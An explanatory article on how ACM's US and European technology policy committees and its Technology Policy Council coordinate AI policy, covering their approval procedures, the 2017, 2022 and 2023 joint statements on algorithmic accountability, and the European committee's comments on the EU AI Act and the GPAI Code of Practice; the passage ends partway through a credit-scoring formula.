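# How ACM's US and European technology policy committees coordinate on AI policy

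## The two committees and the Council above them

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international scientific and professional society for computing, with about 100,000 members. It runs conferences and journals and also gives governments technical advice, much of it through two volunteer committees. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee (the US committee) advises Congress, the federal administration, the courts, and state and local governments in the United States. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee (the European committee) advises the European Commission and other government bodies in Europe, and also responds to British consultations. Since 2019, both have worked under a global body, the ACM Technology Policy Council (the Council).

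Both committees had different names in 2017, when they issued a joint statement on algorithms. The US committee was the ACM US Public Policy Council (USACM), and the European committee was the ACM Europe Council Policy Committee (EUACM), which ACM also called the "ACM Europe Policy Committee". In documents from that period, "Policy Council" therefore means the US committee, not the global body, which did not yet exist. The European committee also reports to the ACM Europe Council, which looks after ACM's European activities in general. The committee's yearly activity report is a chapter in the Europe Council's own report (ACM, 2024).

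### How the Council came about

ACM announced the Council on 20 September 2019 in a press release reproduced in *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019). Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, argued that the leading technology companies have facilities and customers all over the world, so problems such as data breaches and algorithmic bias cross borders too, and computing professionals needed a common place from which to address them. Lorraine Kisselburgh of Purdue University, the founding chair, said that officials everywhere were struggling to govern complicated technologies and that ACM had many people who understood them. The Council was to "strengthen and elevate" the society's policy work. Neither Pancake nor Kisselburgh mentioned any failure of coordination between the two existing committees.

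The change was modest for those committees, at least on paper. They kept their regions and tasks but now worked "under the auspices" of the Council, which was to coordinate the agenda for ACM's policy activities worldwide. The Council's ten founding members included both regional chairs, James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for the US committee and Oliver Grau of Intel for the European one. The announcement contained nothing about the Council approving or vetoing what a regional committee wrote.

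It is hard to tell how much authority "auspices" implies. The trade publication Biometric Update rendered it as "guidance" in *ACM launches Technology Policy Council to guide advocacy efforts*. ACM now uses a stronger verb, saying that the Council "oversees" its policy work globally, while each regional committee deals with the policy leaders of its own region. The US committee's rules, discussed below, give the Council rather less authority than "oversees" suggests.

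ACM lists Virginia Dignum as the Council's chair for 2024–2025 and as co-chair with Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University for 2025–2026. If those dates follow ACM's fiscal year, which ends on 30 June, the co-chairs' term has already ended, and ACM's profiles of the two list neither a renewal nor a later post. Michel Beaudouin-Lafon of Université Paris-Saclay chairs the European committee, according to its 2025 member list.

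In September 2023, ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023) introduced Larry Medsker as chair of the US committee and Jody Westby as vice chair. ACM lists Medsker as chair for 2023–2025, but its public record does not make clear who succeeded him. Alison Derbenwick Miller became ACM's chief executive on 3 August 2026 (ACM, 2026), a post that comes with a seat on the US executive committee.

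### From a draft to a US position

ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures*, dated 9 January 2025, currently govern the US committee. Under these rules, a position passes through three stages.

A subcommittee writes the draft, which may be a statement, a set of principles, a letter or a reply to a government consultation. The executive committee creates and dissolves subcommittees, and the US chair appoints their heads. ACM's *Subcommittees and Chairs* lists eight subcommittees in 2025, including one on AI and algorithms led by Jonathan Smith. With the US chair's approval, any ACM member in good standing may join a subcommittee as a general member without a vote.

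The draft then goes to the US committee for review and comment. ACM says the committee has more than 170 members.

A text needs final approval from both the executive committee and ACM management. The executive committee's five core members are the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. The procedures do not define "ACM management", but it presumably means the society's senior staff. The chief executive, the chief operating officer and the policy director also sit on the executive committee, so the same people may well review a draft twice.

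This group is smaller than the previous one. Medsker (2024) reported in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* that an executive group of seven and a larger "Secretariat" determined formal positions. The Secretariat included the heads of the subcommittees and, as permanent members, former chairs, some of whom had served long before. Medsker also noted that the committee's positions reflect its own analysis and not necessarily ACM's. The 2025 procedures contain no such disclaimer. If the disclaimer still holds, ACM's management can block a US position without being bound by the ones it allows.

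The Council is not responsible for any stage in this sequence, and its chair has influence at only two points. ACM's president consults the Council chair before appointing the US chair and vice chair, which happens in odd-numbered years, and the Council chair has a seat on the executive committee. The European committee is not responsible for any stage either, although its chair also sits on the executive committee.

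The European committee is organised similarly but has a smaller core. *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee Activity Report July 2023-June 2024* (Hankin, 2024) reports 14 voting members, five of whom formed an executive committee that worked by email. The committee admitted general members for the first time that year, and 166 joined. They may suggest and contribute to statements but do not vote. The committee also paid a part-time consultant to promote its texts and maintain contacts with EU policymakers.

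### Who sits on whose committee

The formal tie between the two committees consists of ex officio seats, which people hold because of another office. The US executive committee has six such seats, held by the chair of the Council, the chair of the European committee, ACM's president or a designee, and the three senior staff members already mentioned. The European chair should therefore see a US text on AI before it is released.

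The US chair does not seem to have an equivalent seat on the European committee. In 2025 ACM listed the Council's co-chairs, the president, the chief executive, the chief operating officer and a senior advisor as that committee's ex officio members, but not the US chair. If ACM's listings are accurate, the European chair sees American drafts, but the US chair does not have the same access to European ones.

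Older records make this look less deliberate. In August 2021 ACM listed each regional chair as an ex officio member of the other's committee. Hankin counted the US chair among the European committee's eight ex officio members for the year to June 2024. So the arrangement was once mutual, and the US chair dropped off the European list in the year or so after that.

A change in the European rules could explain that. Hankin did report that the committee had streamlined its procedures, but the same report still included the US chair. An incomplete list is at least as likely. The 2025 list had a single member-at-large and no vice chair, where a year earlier there had been 14 voting members, and it reads like the roster of a committee between terms. ACM's record-keeping on this particular seat is poor in any case. The 2021 list had Hendler in it, although Jeremy Epstein had by then become US chair,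 and Hankin put Epstein in it after Medsker had taken over. The asymmetry is real in the 2025 documents, then, but they are weak evidence that the Europeans decided to do without their American colleague. (A seat whose occupant the committee twice got wrong was perhaps not a very busy one.)

The voting status of ex officio members is clearer in Europe than in the United States. Hankin distinguished the 14 voting members from the eight ex officio members, so the ex officio members almost certainly had no vote. The US procedures describe general members as non-voting and executive committee members as "ex officio, non-voting" on the subcommittees, but they do not apply the term "non-voting" to the ex officio members of the executive committee itself.

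The European chair can probably read and argue but not vote, though the rules do not settle this. The omission could mean that all six vote, but they would then outnumber the five core members. Since a majority of the executive committee can amend the procedures, it would oddly allow ACM's president and staff, together with the two outside chairs, to rewrite the US committee's rules over the objection of everyone who runs it. ACM's practice elsewhere also suggests that the six do not vote.

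Much of the contact between the bodies probably comes more from people who move between them than from these seats. Kisselburgh's ACM profile lists her as a member-at-large of the US committee before she chaired the Council. Hendler chaired the US committee before becoming Council chair in 2021. ACM lists Matthews as co-chair of the US subcommittee on AI and algorithms until 2025, so the European committee has had an ex officio member experienced in US work on AI, even though the US chair has no seat. Beaudouin-Lafon was the Council's vice chair before taking over the European committee. Most of the people who moved came from the US committee, including the first two Council chairs.

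### Regional comments, joint statements and TechBriefs

In most of the committees' publications, one committee writes in its own name to the authorities of its own region. For example, the European committee made recommendations to the European Commission on climate disclosure under the EU AI Act.

The US and European committees sometimes comment separately on the same subject. In October 2023, the G7 governments were drafting principles for advanced AI. The European committee answered a European Commission survey about them on 20 October, and the US committee sent its comments to the Departments of State and Commerce on 24 October. A month later, the European committee alone sent comments on AI terminology to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. A webinar on AI regulation, held on 19 October 2023, does appear in both committees' annual reports for that year.

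Joint statements are much rarer. These are policy texts that both committees have approved or written together, as in 2017 and 2022. Medsker planned for more such cooperation and wrote that the US committee would work with its European counterpart to find concerns the two might address jointly.

The Council publishes TechBriefs, short technical bulletins meant to inform policymakers. Unlike regional comments and joint statements, they do not recommend policies. The 2019 announcement said there would be one every two months, but by 2024 they were quarterly. According to *ACM Technology Policy Council TechBriefs Committee FY 2024 Annual Report* (Shapiro, 2024), a committee of the Council treats each issue as a separate project. Outside experts or ACM members write it, and a contract editor works with them from early in the drafting. The committee decides by consensus. Its eight voting members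 that year included one representative of each regional committee, two more members from the US side and one more from the European side. The report lists three ex officio members in a separate column, as in Hankin's report.

On the TechBriefs Committee, therefore, Americans and Europeans have to agree on a text, which the rules for regional comments do not require. Still, a TechBrief's authors often come from one side. Seven people wrote the early 2024 TechBrief on automated vehicles, and Medsker, one of the seven, marked six as members of the US committee. Bran Knowles, one of the two people who wrote the TechBrief on trusted AI, was the European committee's representative on the TechBriefs Committee. The series covered generative AI in the summer of 2023 and agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, in 2026.

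Shapiro reported more than 61,000 downloads of TechBriefs by mid-2024, though the figure doesn't show how many readers were policymakers. Shapiro also acknowledged that the committee "trends older, Western, academic, male, and white" and that attempts to make the bulletins international had varied in success.

### Places without a committee, and cases without a rule

The Council is global, but its two regional committees leave most of the world uncovered. To address this, ACM formed the Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee, which it was presenting as new in October 2025. In *Shape the Future of Tech Policy* (2025), ACM invited members anywhere in the world to join and announced an introductory event for 6 November, with speakers on policy work in India and Latin America.

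ACM's *Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee* describes two jobs for the committee. The first is to respond to policy developments and deal with governments wherever no regional committee exists. The second is to find regions with enough policy activity and enough local experts to support their own committee. It is to develop metrics for deciding when a region is ready, and until then it gives the emerging group guidance and infrastructure. If the plan works, the committee will cover fewer regions over time, and the Council will have more than two regional committees to coordinate.

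That would further strain rules that already provide little guidance for two committees. The US procedures contain no separate route for a joint statement. Presumably each committee approves the text under its own rules, as happened in 2017. The US committee approved the principles first that year, and the European committee followed on 25 May. Either committee could then block a joint statement by declining to approve it, but the US procedures would not stop the other from publishing the same text alone.

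The procedures also do not require the US committee to consult the European one before commenting on a subject that concerns both, apart from whatever the European chair learns through an ex officio seat. They provide no way to reconcile conflicting regional positions, and they do not make the Council the arbiter. ACM management could in principle withhold approval from a US text because it contradicted a European one, but the procedures list no grounds for refusal.

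## The joint statements on algorithms and generative AI

### How an American text became a joint one

The two-page *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) sets out seven principles for organisations that use computers to make decisions about people. In June 2016 USACM, the US committee at the time, approved a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability, which Simson Garfinkel and Jeanna Matthews came to co-chair. The group began work on the statement, and USACM released it on 12 January 2017 with ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017). Statements then needed the approval of all of USACM.

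Stuart Shapiro, USACM's chair, said that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased results but would keep computing professionals alert to bias and help them limit the harm.

EUACM, ACM's European policy committee at the time, endorsed the statement on 25 May. ACM's policy director, Renee Dopplick, then told USACM's members that ACM was reissuing it as a joint statement. Dopplick said that showing shared support would help ACM expand its "policy and media impacts". The message appears in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI). Nothing in the message suggests that EUACM had asked for changes.

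The January and May texts are nearly identical. The January text is ACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), and the US committee later attached the May text to ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The explanatory paragraphs and all seven principles match word for word. The May heading gives both approval dates, and the attached copy lacks a footnote citing a US Federal Trade Commission report on big data. That copy has the US committee's 2021 letterhead, so the footnote may have been removed later. The European committee added no references, not even to the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU had adopted a year earlier and which has rules on automated decisions.

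USACM also hosted the main public event, a panel at the National Press Club in Washington on 14 September 2017. *ACM US Public Policy Council to Host Panel on Algorithmic Transparency* (Wright, 2017) lists Garfinkel as moderator and five speakers: Matthews, Geoff Cohen of the consultancy Stroz Friedberg, Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University, Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and Dan Rubins of the company Legal Robot. None of them is listed with a role in EUACM. Koene came from a European university but spoke for the engineering society IEEE and the research project UnBias, according to UnBias' *USACM Panel on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*.

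Wilhelm's post for ACM's German chapter, *ACM Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, introduced the text as the work of both bodies. Others overlooked the European endorsement. *Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2018 primer from the American research institute Data & Society, credits USACM alone. Even the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, from the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, lists the statement under the United States.

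### The seven principles, applied to a rejected loan

Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring system from a software company. The company trained the system on the bank's past lending, and the bank used to lend very little in one area of the city. An applicant from that area who would have repaid gets a low score and no loan.

The strongest verb in the seven principles is "should", and some passages only encourage organisations to act. The principles also differ in whom they address, which matters a good deal to the applicant.

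Under the awareness principle, owners, designers, builders, users and other stakeholders "should be aware" of possible biases and the harm they can do. The software company and the bank's loan officers should therefore know that prejudices in old lending records can carry over into new scores, but this principle does not require them to do anything about it. Garfinkel, Matthews, Shapiro and Jonathan Smith interpreted awareness differently in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, in September 2017. They took it to mean educating the public about the extent to which computers make decisions, so the applicant should also learn that a machine produced the score.

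Under the access and redress principle, regulators "should encourage" mechanisms through which people can question decisions and obtain redress. The applicant needs such a mechanism, but the principle does not direct the bank to provide one. A regulator must first encourage it, and the bank must then agree.

The accountability principle applies to institutions, in this case the bank. The bank should answer for the rejection and cannot send the applicant to the software company or blame the computer. The phrase "should be held responsible" does not specify by whom.

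Explanation is the most weakly worded of the seven. Institutions, and also "systems", "are encouraged" but not required to explain both the general procedure and the specific decision. The bank might explain that its scores combine income, debts and address, and that the address pushed this applicant below the cut-off. Garfinkel and colleagues go much further in their article, writing that the logic of an algorithm "must be communicable in human terms", however complex it is.

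Under the data provenance principle, builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and explore the biases that the collection may have introduced. This principle comes closest to addressing the cause of the error in this example, because a decent description would show how few loans came from the applicant's district. The principle favours public scrutiny of the data but allows exceptions.

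Under the auditability principle, models, algorithms, data and decisions should be recorded so that they can be audited when harm is suspected, but the principle doesn't specify who should record them. In practice, the bank would have to keep the applicant's data, the score and the model version, and the software company would have to keep the training data. Otherwise, nobody could reconstruct the rejection after the next software update.

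Institutions are also responsible for validation and testing. The bank should rigorously validate its model, document the methods and results, and routinely test for discriminatory harm, but the principle only encourages it to publish its findings. Comparing creditworthy applicants from different districts could reveal the pattern behind this rejection. But if a typing error in the applicant's income had caused the rejection, a test for discrimination would not detect it, and the applicant would again have to rely on redress.

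### Responsibility without explanation

The drafters accepted algorithms whose decisions people cannot explain and held the institutions using them responsible for the results, rather than asking policymakers to permit only explainable algorithms. They did so for practical reasons, since some algorithms are hard to explain and transparency can be expensive, expose trade secrets or invade privacy.

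On responsibility, the statement urges policymakers to hold institutions that use analytics to the same standards as institutions where people have traditionally made the decisions. A bank answers for its loan officers even though nobody can inspect how an officer reached a judgement, and on this view it should answer for its software in the same way. If a bank could be excused because its software was opaque, it would have a reason to buy the system it understood least.

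American courts use a system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the maker, replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Data & Society described this as a case in which nobody had to account for the bias because it was unclear who was liable. The 2017 principle would at least have made the courts answerable for their use of the scores. It would not have settled whether the scores were fair, since Northpointe and ProPublica used different definitions of fairness and the ACM statement offers none.

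The bank is responsible for a wrong loan decision, but someone has to show that the decision was wrong, and an applicant without an explanation may not know where to look. Accountability without explanation can therefore work only if good records exist and an outsider can examine them. The statement assigns record-keeping to no one in particular and relies on a regulator to encourage outside examination.

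### Trade secrets and the lack of enforcement

The exceptions in the data provenance principle make such an examination harder. Privacy, trade secrets and the risk of malicious people gaming the system can each justify restricting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". If the software company decides who is authorised, it can choose a friendly examiner or none at all. Data & Society, where Matthews was then a fellow, complained that trade secrecy puts much of the collection and use of personal data beyond the control of citizens and regulators.

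*Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) describes two cases in which outside access revealed flaws in an algorithm. For years, defence experts in New York City could not see the source code of FST, a program that matches DNA evidence to suspects. When a court finally allowed a review under a protective order, the expert found poor software quality and an undisclosed method that discarded data that might have helped the defence. In Idaho, people who asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped were first told that the formula was a trade secret. Forced disclosures later revealed incorrect input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula.

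In the New York case, one qualified expert bound by a protective order was enough to find the faults, so restricted access can be useful. The harm came from the years when the defence had no access at all, and the 2017 statement does not rule out denying access entirely. Matthews's article repeats the seven principles almost verbatim but omits the sentence with the trade-secret exception.

Critics have also pointed to the lack of sanctions. According to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), ACM and IEEE can only expel a member, who can then keep practising because the profession requires no licence. Principles without sanctions may therefore give false assurance. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) makes the same criticism but relies on the 2019 paper for it, so the two are hardly independent. Both discuss codes of ethics for individual professionals. The joint statement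 is even harder to enforce, because its main duties fall on banks, courts and other institutions, over which ACM has no disciplinary power.

AlgorithmWatch nevertheless classifies the statement as a "binding agreement", which is wrong. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, reported that only a fraction of the more than 160 guidelines in the inventory had the necessary enforcement mechanisms. ACM's statement lacks these mechanisms.

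Garfinkel and colleagues did not claim that the principles would enforce themselves. They thought self-regulation was possible only where an industry agrees on standards, and they hoped the principles would help it to agree. If policymakers preferred regulation, the principles could provide a basis for it, as the Code of Fair Information Practices had for decades of privacy rules. This is a reasonable defence of the lack of sanctions, since punishing banks is not an advisory body's role. It is a weaker defence of the wording, because a legislator who copied "are encouraged to produce explanations" into a statute would create no duty.

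The principles on records, data and testing would carry over into law better. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) argues that the principles' technical phrasing suits automated compliance checks. It also argues that the principles are tied to the machine learning of their time and need revision for more autonomous, self-learning systems.

### The 2022 statement

In 2018 the European committee and Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments, published ten recommendations on automated decision-making. ACM reported that these included more public money for non-commercial research and better technical and social education. The 2017 statement, which the committee had endorsed, does not mention either.

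The European committee helped draft the next joint text, the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*. ACM (2022) described it as a Council release that the US and European committees had written jointly. It is dated 18 October 2022, three years after ACM created the Council. The 2017 statement had a separate approval date for each committee, but this one has a single date.

*Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists Baeza-Yates and Matthews as lead authors, eight people who made important contributions, and 15 who gave comments and other help. From the European side, Bran Knowles was among the eight, and Oliver Grau, Chris Hankin and Michel Beaudouin-Lafon were among the 15. The American core of 2017 was still involved. All four people who wrote the *Communications* article reappear: Matthews as a lead author, Garfinkel and Shapiro as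 contributors, and Smith among the commenters.

The seven principles became nine:

| 2022 principle | Source in the 2017 statement | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and competency | None | Designers need authority, expertise and a scientific basis for the system |
| Minimizing harm | Awareness; part of validation and testing | Organisations should routinely assess impacts and reduce harm |
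| Security and privacy | None as a principle | Protection at every stage; in 2017 privacy was only a reason to limit disclosure |
| Transparency | Data provenance; part of validation and testing | Covers variables and models as well as data; outsiders should be able to test |
| Interpretability and explainability | Explanation | Separates general procedures from specific decisions; warns against after-the-fact rationalisations |
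| Maintainability | Part of validation and testing | Evidence of soundness throughout the system's life, with retraining where necessary |
| Contestability and auditability | Access and redress; auditability | Merges the two and asks for public auditing strategies |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability | Covers the whole system as deployed, with plans to fix or suspend it |
| Limiting environmental impacts | None | Systems should report estimated impacts, including carbon emissions |

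Environmental impact, one of the nine principles in the 2022 statement, was new. The statement drops no 2017 principle outright, although awareness and validation no longer have their own headings. It does soften one duty, only encouraging developers to document how they selected datasets, variables and models, whereas the 2017 statement said builders "should" keep a description of how they had collected their data.

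Elsewhere the committees went further than before, saying that independent verification should be mandatory for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being. They also said that projects without a clear scientific basis, such as software that infers personality from a photograph of a face, should not go into use at all. They narrowed the trade-secret exception, which closes much of the gap in the New York DNA case. Developers can still cite secrecy to restrict access to qualified people only, but secrecy should not limit third-party scrutiny or excuse developers from admitting and repairing errors.

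Several of these additions resemble what Matthews had proposed in 2019. Matthews had objected to terms of service that stop people from publishing test results, asked for interfaces that outside testers could use, and doubted that market forces alone would get errors fixed. All three points are in the 2022 statement. Diakopoulos, one of the speakers in Washington, had already advocated impact assessments. With other researchers, Diakopoulos had drawn up a rival set of principles and a "social impact statement" for algorithms. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the five principles as responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. None of this proves who wrote which passage, but one can trace much of the new material to people in the American discussion. A distinctly European contribution is harder to identify.

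The committees also took a clearer position on regulation than Garfinkel and colleagues had in 2017, when they left the choice between self-regulation and law to others. Baeza-Yates and Matthews argued that companies' interests differ from those of society, so public policy must require, "or at least encourage", impact assessments and suitable levels of explanation and auditing. The statement adds four general recommendations: builders and operators should meet the standards that apply to people making equivalent decisions, developers should assess impacts before deployment, policymakers should mandate audit trails, and operators should answer for their decisions whether or not they used an algorithm.

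The statement's recommendations would improve how the loan applicant is treated, and some of them might have prevented the rejection. The statement calls for more transparency in areas where the stakes are higher, including credit. Under the statement, the software company should have assessed the system's impact before the bank began to use it. The system should report a confidence level with each score, and a loan officer should step in when confidence is low. Outsiders should be able to test the system. Once the bank finds the fault, it should document how it will correct it and when it would stop using the system.

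The committees kept the wording on redress almost unchanged from 2017, so regulators still "should encourage" the adoption of mechanisms for it. They also left liability to law and public policy, which means the bank's responsibility does not by itself entitle the applicant to compensation. They called the nine principles "inspirational", a starting point for discussion, research and governance methods. The criticism about enforcement therefore still applies, though this time the committees asked governments directly for some of the rules that ACM could not impose.

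### Generative AI in 2023

The third joint text followed on 27 June 2023, eight months after the second. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, computer code and other content. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) describes eight principles for these systems. Four were new, covering ownership, limits on use, control over personal data, and correcting errors. The other four adapted the 2022 principles on transparency, auditability and contestability, environmental impact, and security and privacy.

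The committees kept all nine principles from 2022, revising four and reaffirming five in their original wording. By elimination, the five unchanged principles must be those on legitimacy and competency, minimising harm, interpretability and explainability, maintainability, and accountability and responsibility.

AI Matters (2023), the newsletter of ACM's AI group, lists the text as "Joint Principles" and credits the Council and both regional committees. The listing does not distinguish those who drafted the text from those who approved it, so it is stronger evidence that the three bodies jointly own the text than that they shared the writing equally. The drafters also drew on a January 2023 Council TechBrief about safer algorithmic systems, although TechBriefs do not recommend policies.

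In 2017 the European committee accepted an American document without changing the wording of its principles. By 2023 the two committees had a joint text to revise, and they could respond to a new technology within months because they had already agreed on most of what they wanted to say.

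## What the European committee told the EU about the AI Act

In their joint statements, the two committees asked governments for rules on algorithms. The EU AI Act contains such rules, and they are binding on companies and public authorities. Between 2021 and 2025, the European committee sent the European Commission a series of comments on the Act and on the documents that explain how to apply it. The Commission proposed the Act and now enforces parts of it.

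### The Act and its timetable

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, including those that assess job applicants or borrowers, must meet requirements such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, and most face few or no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most capable of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps providers of general-purpose models show that they comply.

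The rules take effect in stages, and the EU has already moved some of the dates. On 19 November 2025 the Commission put forward a "Digital Omnibus on AI" in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Parliament and the Council adopted an amended version as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The legislators said they moved the dates because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking systems. They also weakened the duty to train staff in AI and added two prohibitions.

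The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), gives the current main dates below, and Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* is the source for the penalties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
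| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general; the Commission can penalise providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
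| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws (previously 2 August 2027) |

The National Law Review notes that credit assessment is among the Annex III uses, so the rejected loan applicant from the previous section would wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

The European committee does not appear to have commented on the omnibus, although a reply to a Commission consultation could be missing from ACM's lists.

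### Early requests for precision

The committee first commented on the Act on 5 August 2021, a day before the deadline for feedback on the original proposal. It supported the risk-based approach but wanted a more precise hierarchy of risks in Articles 6 and 7. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 7 lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses. The precision matters because only high-risk systems have to meet a long list of requirements, and a vague boundary could separate very similar systems.

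The final Article 6 is more refined in one respect, because it exempts a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document that assessment, but somebody still has to decide what "significant" means. The Commission's guidelines on this were still a draft in mid-2026, when a digital rights group warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent decisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. Five years on, the committee's request looks well founded but only partly met.

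The next submission concerned a panel of independent scientists who would help the authorities enforce the Act. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (15 November 2024), the committee recommended that the Commission define the panel's work before fixing its size, include experts in fields such as ethics, law and behavioural science, and reconsider a limit of three experts per member state. A strict national quota could exclude the best people in a specialty found in only a few countries.

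### A code for providers that also concerned deployers

Twelve days later, in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the committee made 12 recommendations on the first draft of the Code of Practice. Several would widen the code's coverage. The drafters had concentrated on models that produce text and images, and the committee pointed out that general-purpose models can also work with tables or time series, classify things, or predict numbers. It also wanted standard templates for registering models, so that a company releasing frequent new versions would not have to start again each time.

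The committee mainly objected that the Code, though addressed to providers, also contained expectations for deployers. For example, a hospital might build a tool for ranking emergency patients on top of a general-purpose model. The provider can test the model before release, but the hospital decides which patients the tool will rank and whether a nurse checks the result. If the Code set rules for those decisions, it would create expectations for a hospital that had not signed it and had probably not helped draft it. The committee therefore wanted the Code to cover only development and release. Failing that, it wanted the Commission to extend the Code to deployment openly and give deployers proper representation in the working groups.

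This is a sound argument about who should have which duties. It does not justify leaving use out of a provider's code, because a provider can hardly judge a model's risk without considering what people will do with it. The committee made this point in December, when it told the Commission that model, system and use are interconnected and that the risks depend on how they relate. It cited its own first recommendation on the Code in support, although that recommendation's main request was to separate the two scopes, which it conceded was hard to do.

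The safety chapter of the final Code applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs who drafted it assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these companies must examine both a model's capabilities and its "affordances", which depend on the setting in which it operates. So the hospital has no duties under the chapter, but the provider has to consider how its model might be used in hospitals. This addresses the fair part of the committee's objection without granting the narrower scope it asked for.

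### Likelihood and severity

The committee also wanted the Code to rank risks by likelihood as well as potential harm. It suggested a quadrant with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and later proposed a sentence for the Code saying that risk tiers should take both into account. It modeled this approach on how banks manage operational risk.

Probability and severity do need to be considered separately. A fault with a 10% chance each year of causing a €1 million loss has an expected annual cost of €100,000. So does a disaster with a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a €10 billion loss. A ranking by expected cost would treat them alike, and a ranking by severity alone would ignore how unlikely the disaster is. In a quadrant they are in opposite corners, and a company can respond to the first with routine repairs and to the second with safeguards it hopes never to use.

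The likelihood is hard to estimate. Banks can use long records to estimate how often fraud and failed payments happen, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons. The committee suggested calculating probabilities from measures of whether a system is sustainable, accurate, fair and explainable, but a model could score well on all four and still help an attacker. With so little data, a provider could also choose a low estimate and move a catastrophic risk into a lower risk tier.

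The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adopted half of the committee's idea. Companies that sign it must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. But they must define the risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. A company can test capabilities before release, which makes them a more practical basis for a threshold than the frequency of events that have not happened yet. The committee was right that an assessment needs both probability and severity, but its proposed sentence on tiers would have been hard to apply to the worst cases.

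### Automated AI research

The first draft of the Code listed the automated use of models for AI research and development as a systemic risk. The committee asked the Commission to remove it, arguing that faster AI development should not be seen as detrimental to European science. It did not elaborate, but its reasoning was probably that laboratories could test more ideas with the same staff if software designed, ran and analysed their experiments. This would help European universities that cannot hire as many researchers as a large technology company. Providers might be slower to offer such software if the Code treated its use as a systemic risk.

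The committee similarly objected that the draft counted "long horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" as a dangerous capability. Businesses commonly use machine learning to forecast demand, at little risk to anyone.

The argument about science shows that automated research has benefits, which few people dispute, but not that the risks are small. A model that helps biologists design vaccines is also useful, and the Code's drafters were still right to worry about biological weapons. Listing something as a systemic risk also does not forbid it. The provider has to assess the risk and keep it acceptable, and researchers can go on using the model.

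This use also raises specific concerns. Evaluators and regulators have less time to examine each model if it helps to produce the next one quickly. A flaw in a model that does research could pass into its successors, while fewer people would understand the work well enough to notice. The committee wrote in a footnote that the role of the "human in the loop" should be a key consideration in judging dangerous capabilities, and automated research reduces that role. The safety chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not cover an ordinary demand-forecasting tool.

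The committee's request to remove automated AI research was only partly met. The final Code names four risks that providers must always assess, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not one of them, but an appendix to the Code includes the capability to automate it among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with long-horizon planning. This placement is sensible because faster research, though not a harm in itself, as the committee said, can contribute to one, such as the loss of control over a model.

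### Credit scoring and the definition of an AI system

In December 2024 the committee answered a Commission survey on the Act's definition of an AI system and its prohibited practices. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An accompanying recital excludes simpler traditional software and programs that only follow rules written by people. The Commission noted that statistical methods such as logistic regression had raised questions about where the boundary lay.

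In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) on these questions, the committee objected to excluding "statistical methods" and gave credit scoring as its example. In a logistic regression, a lender multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or existing debt, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of repayment:

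p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

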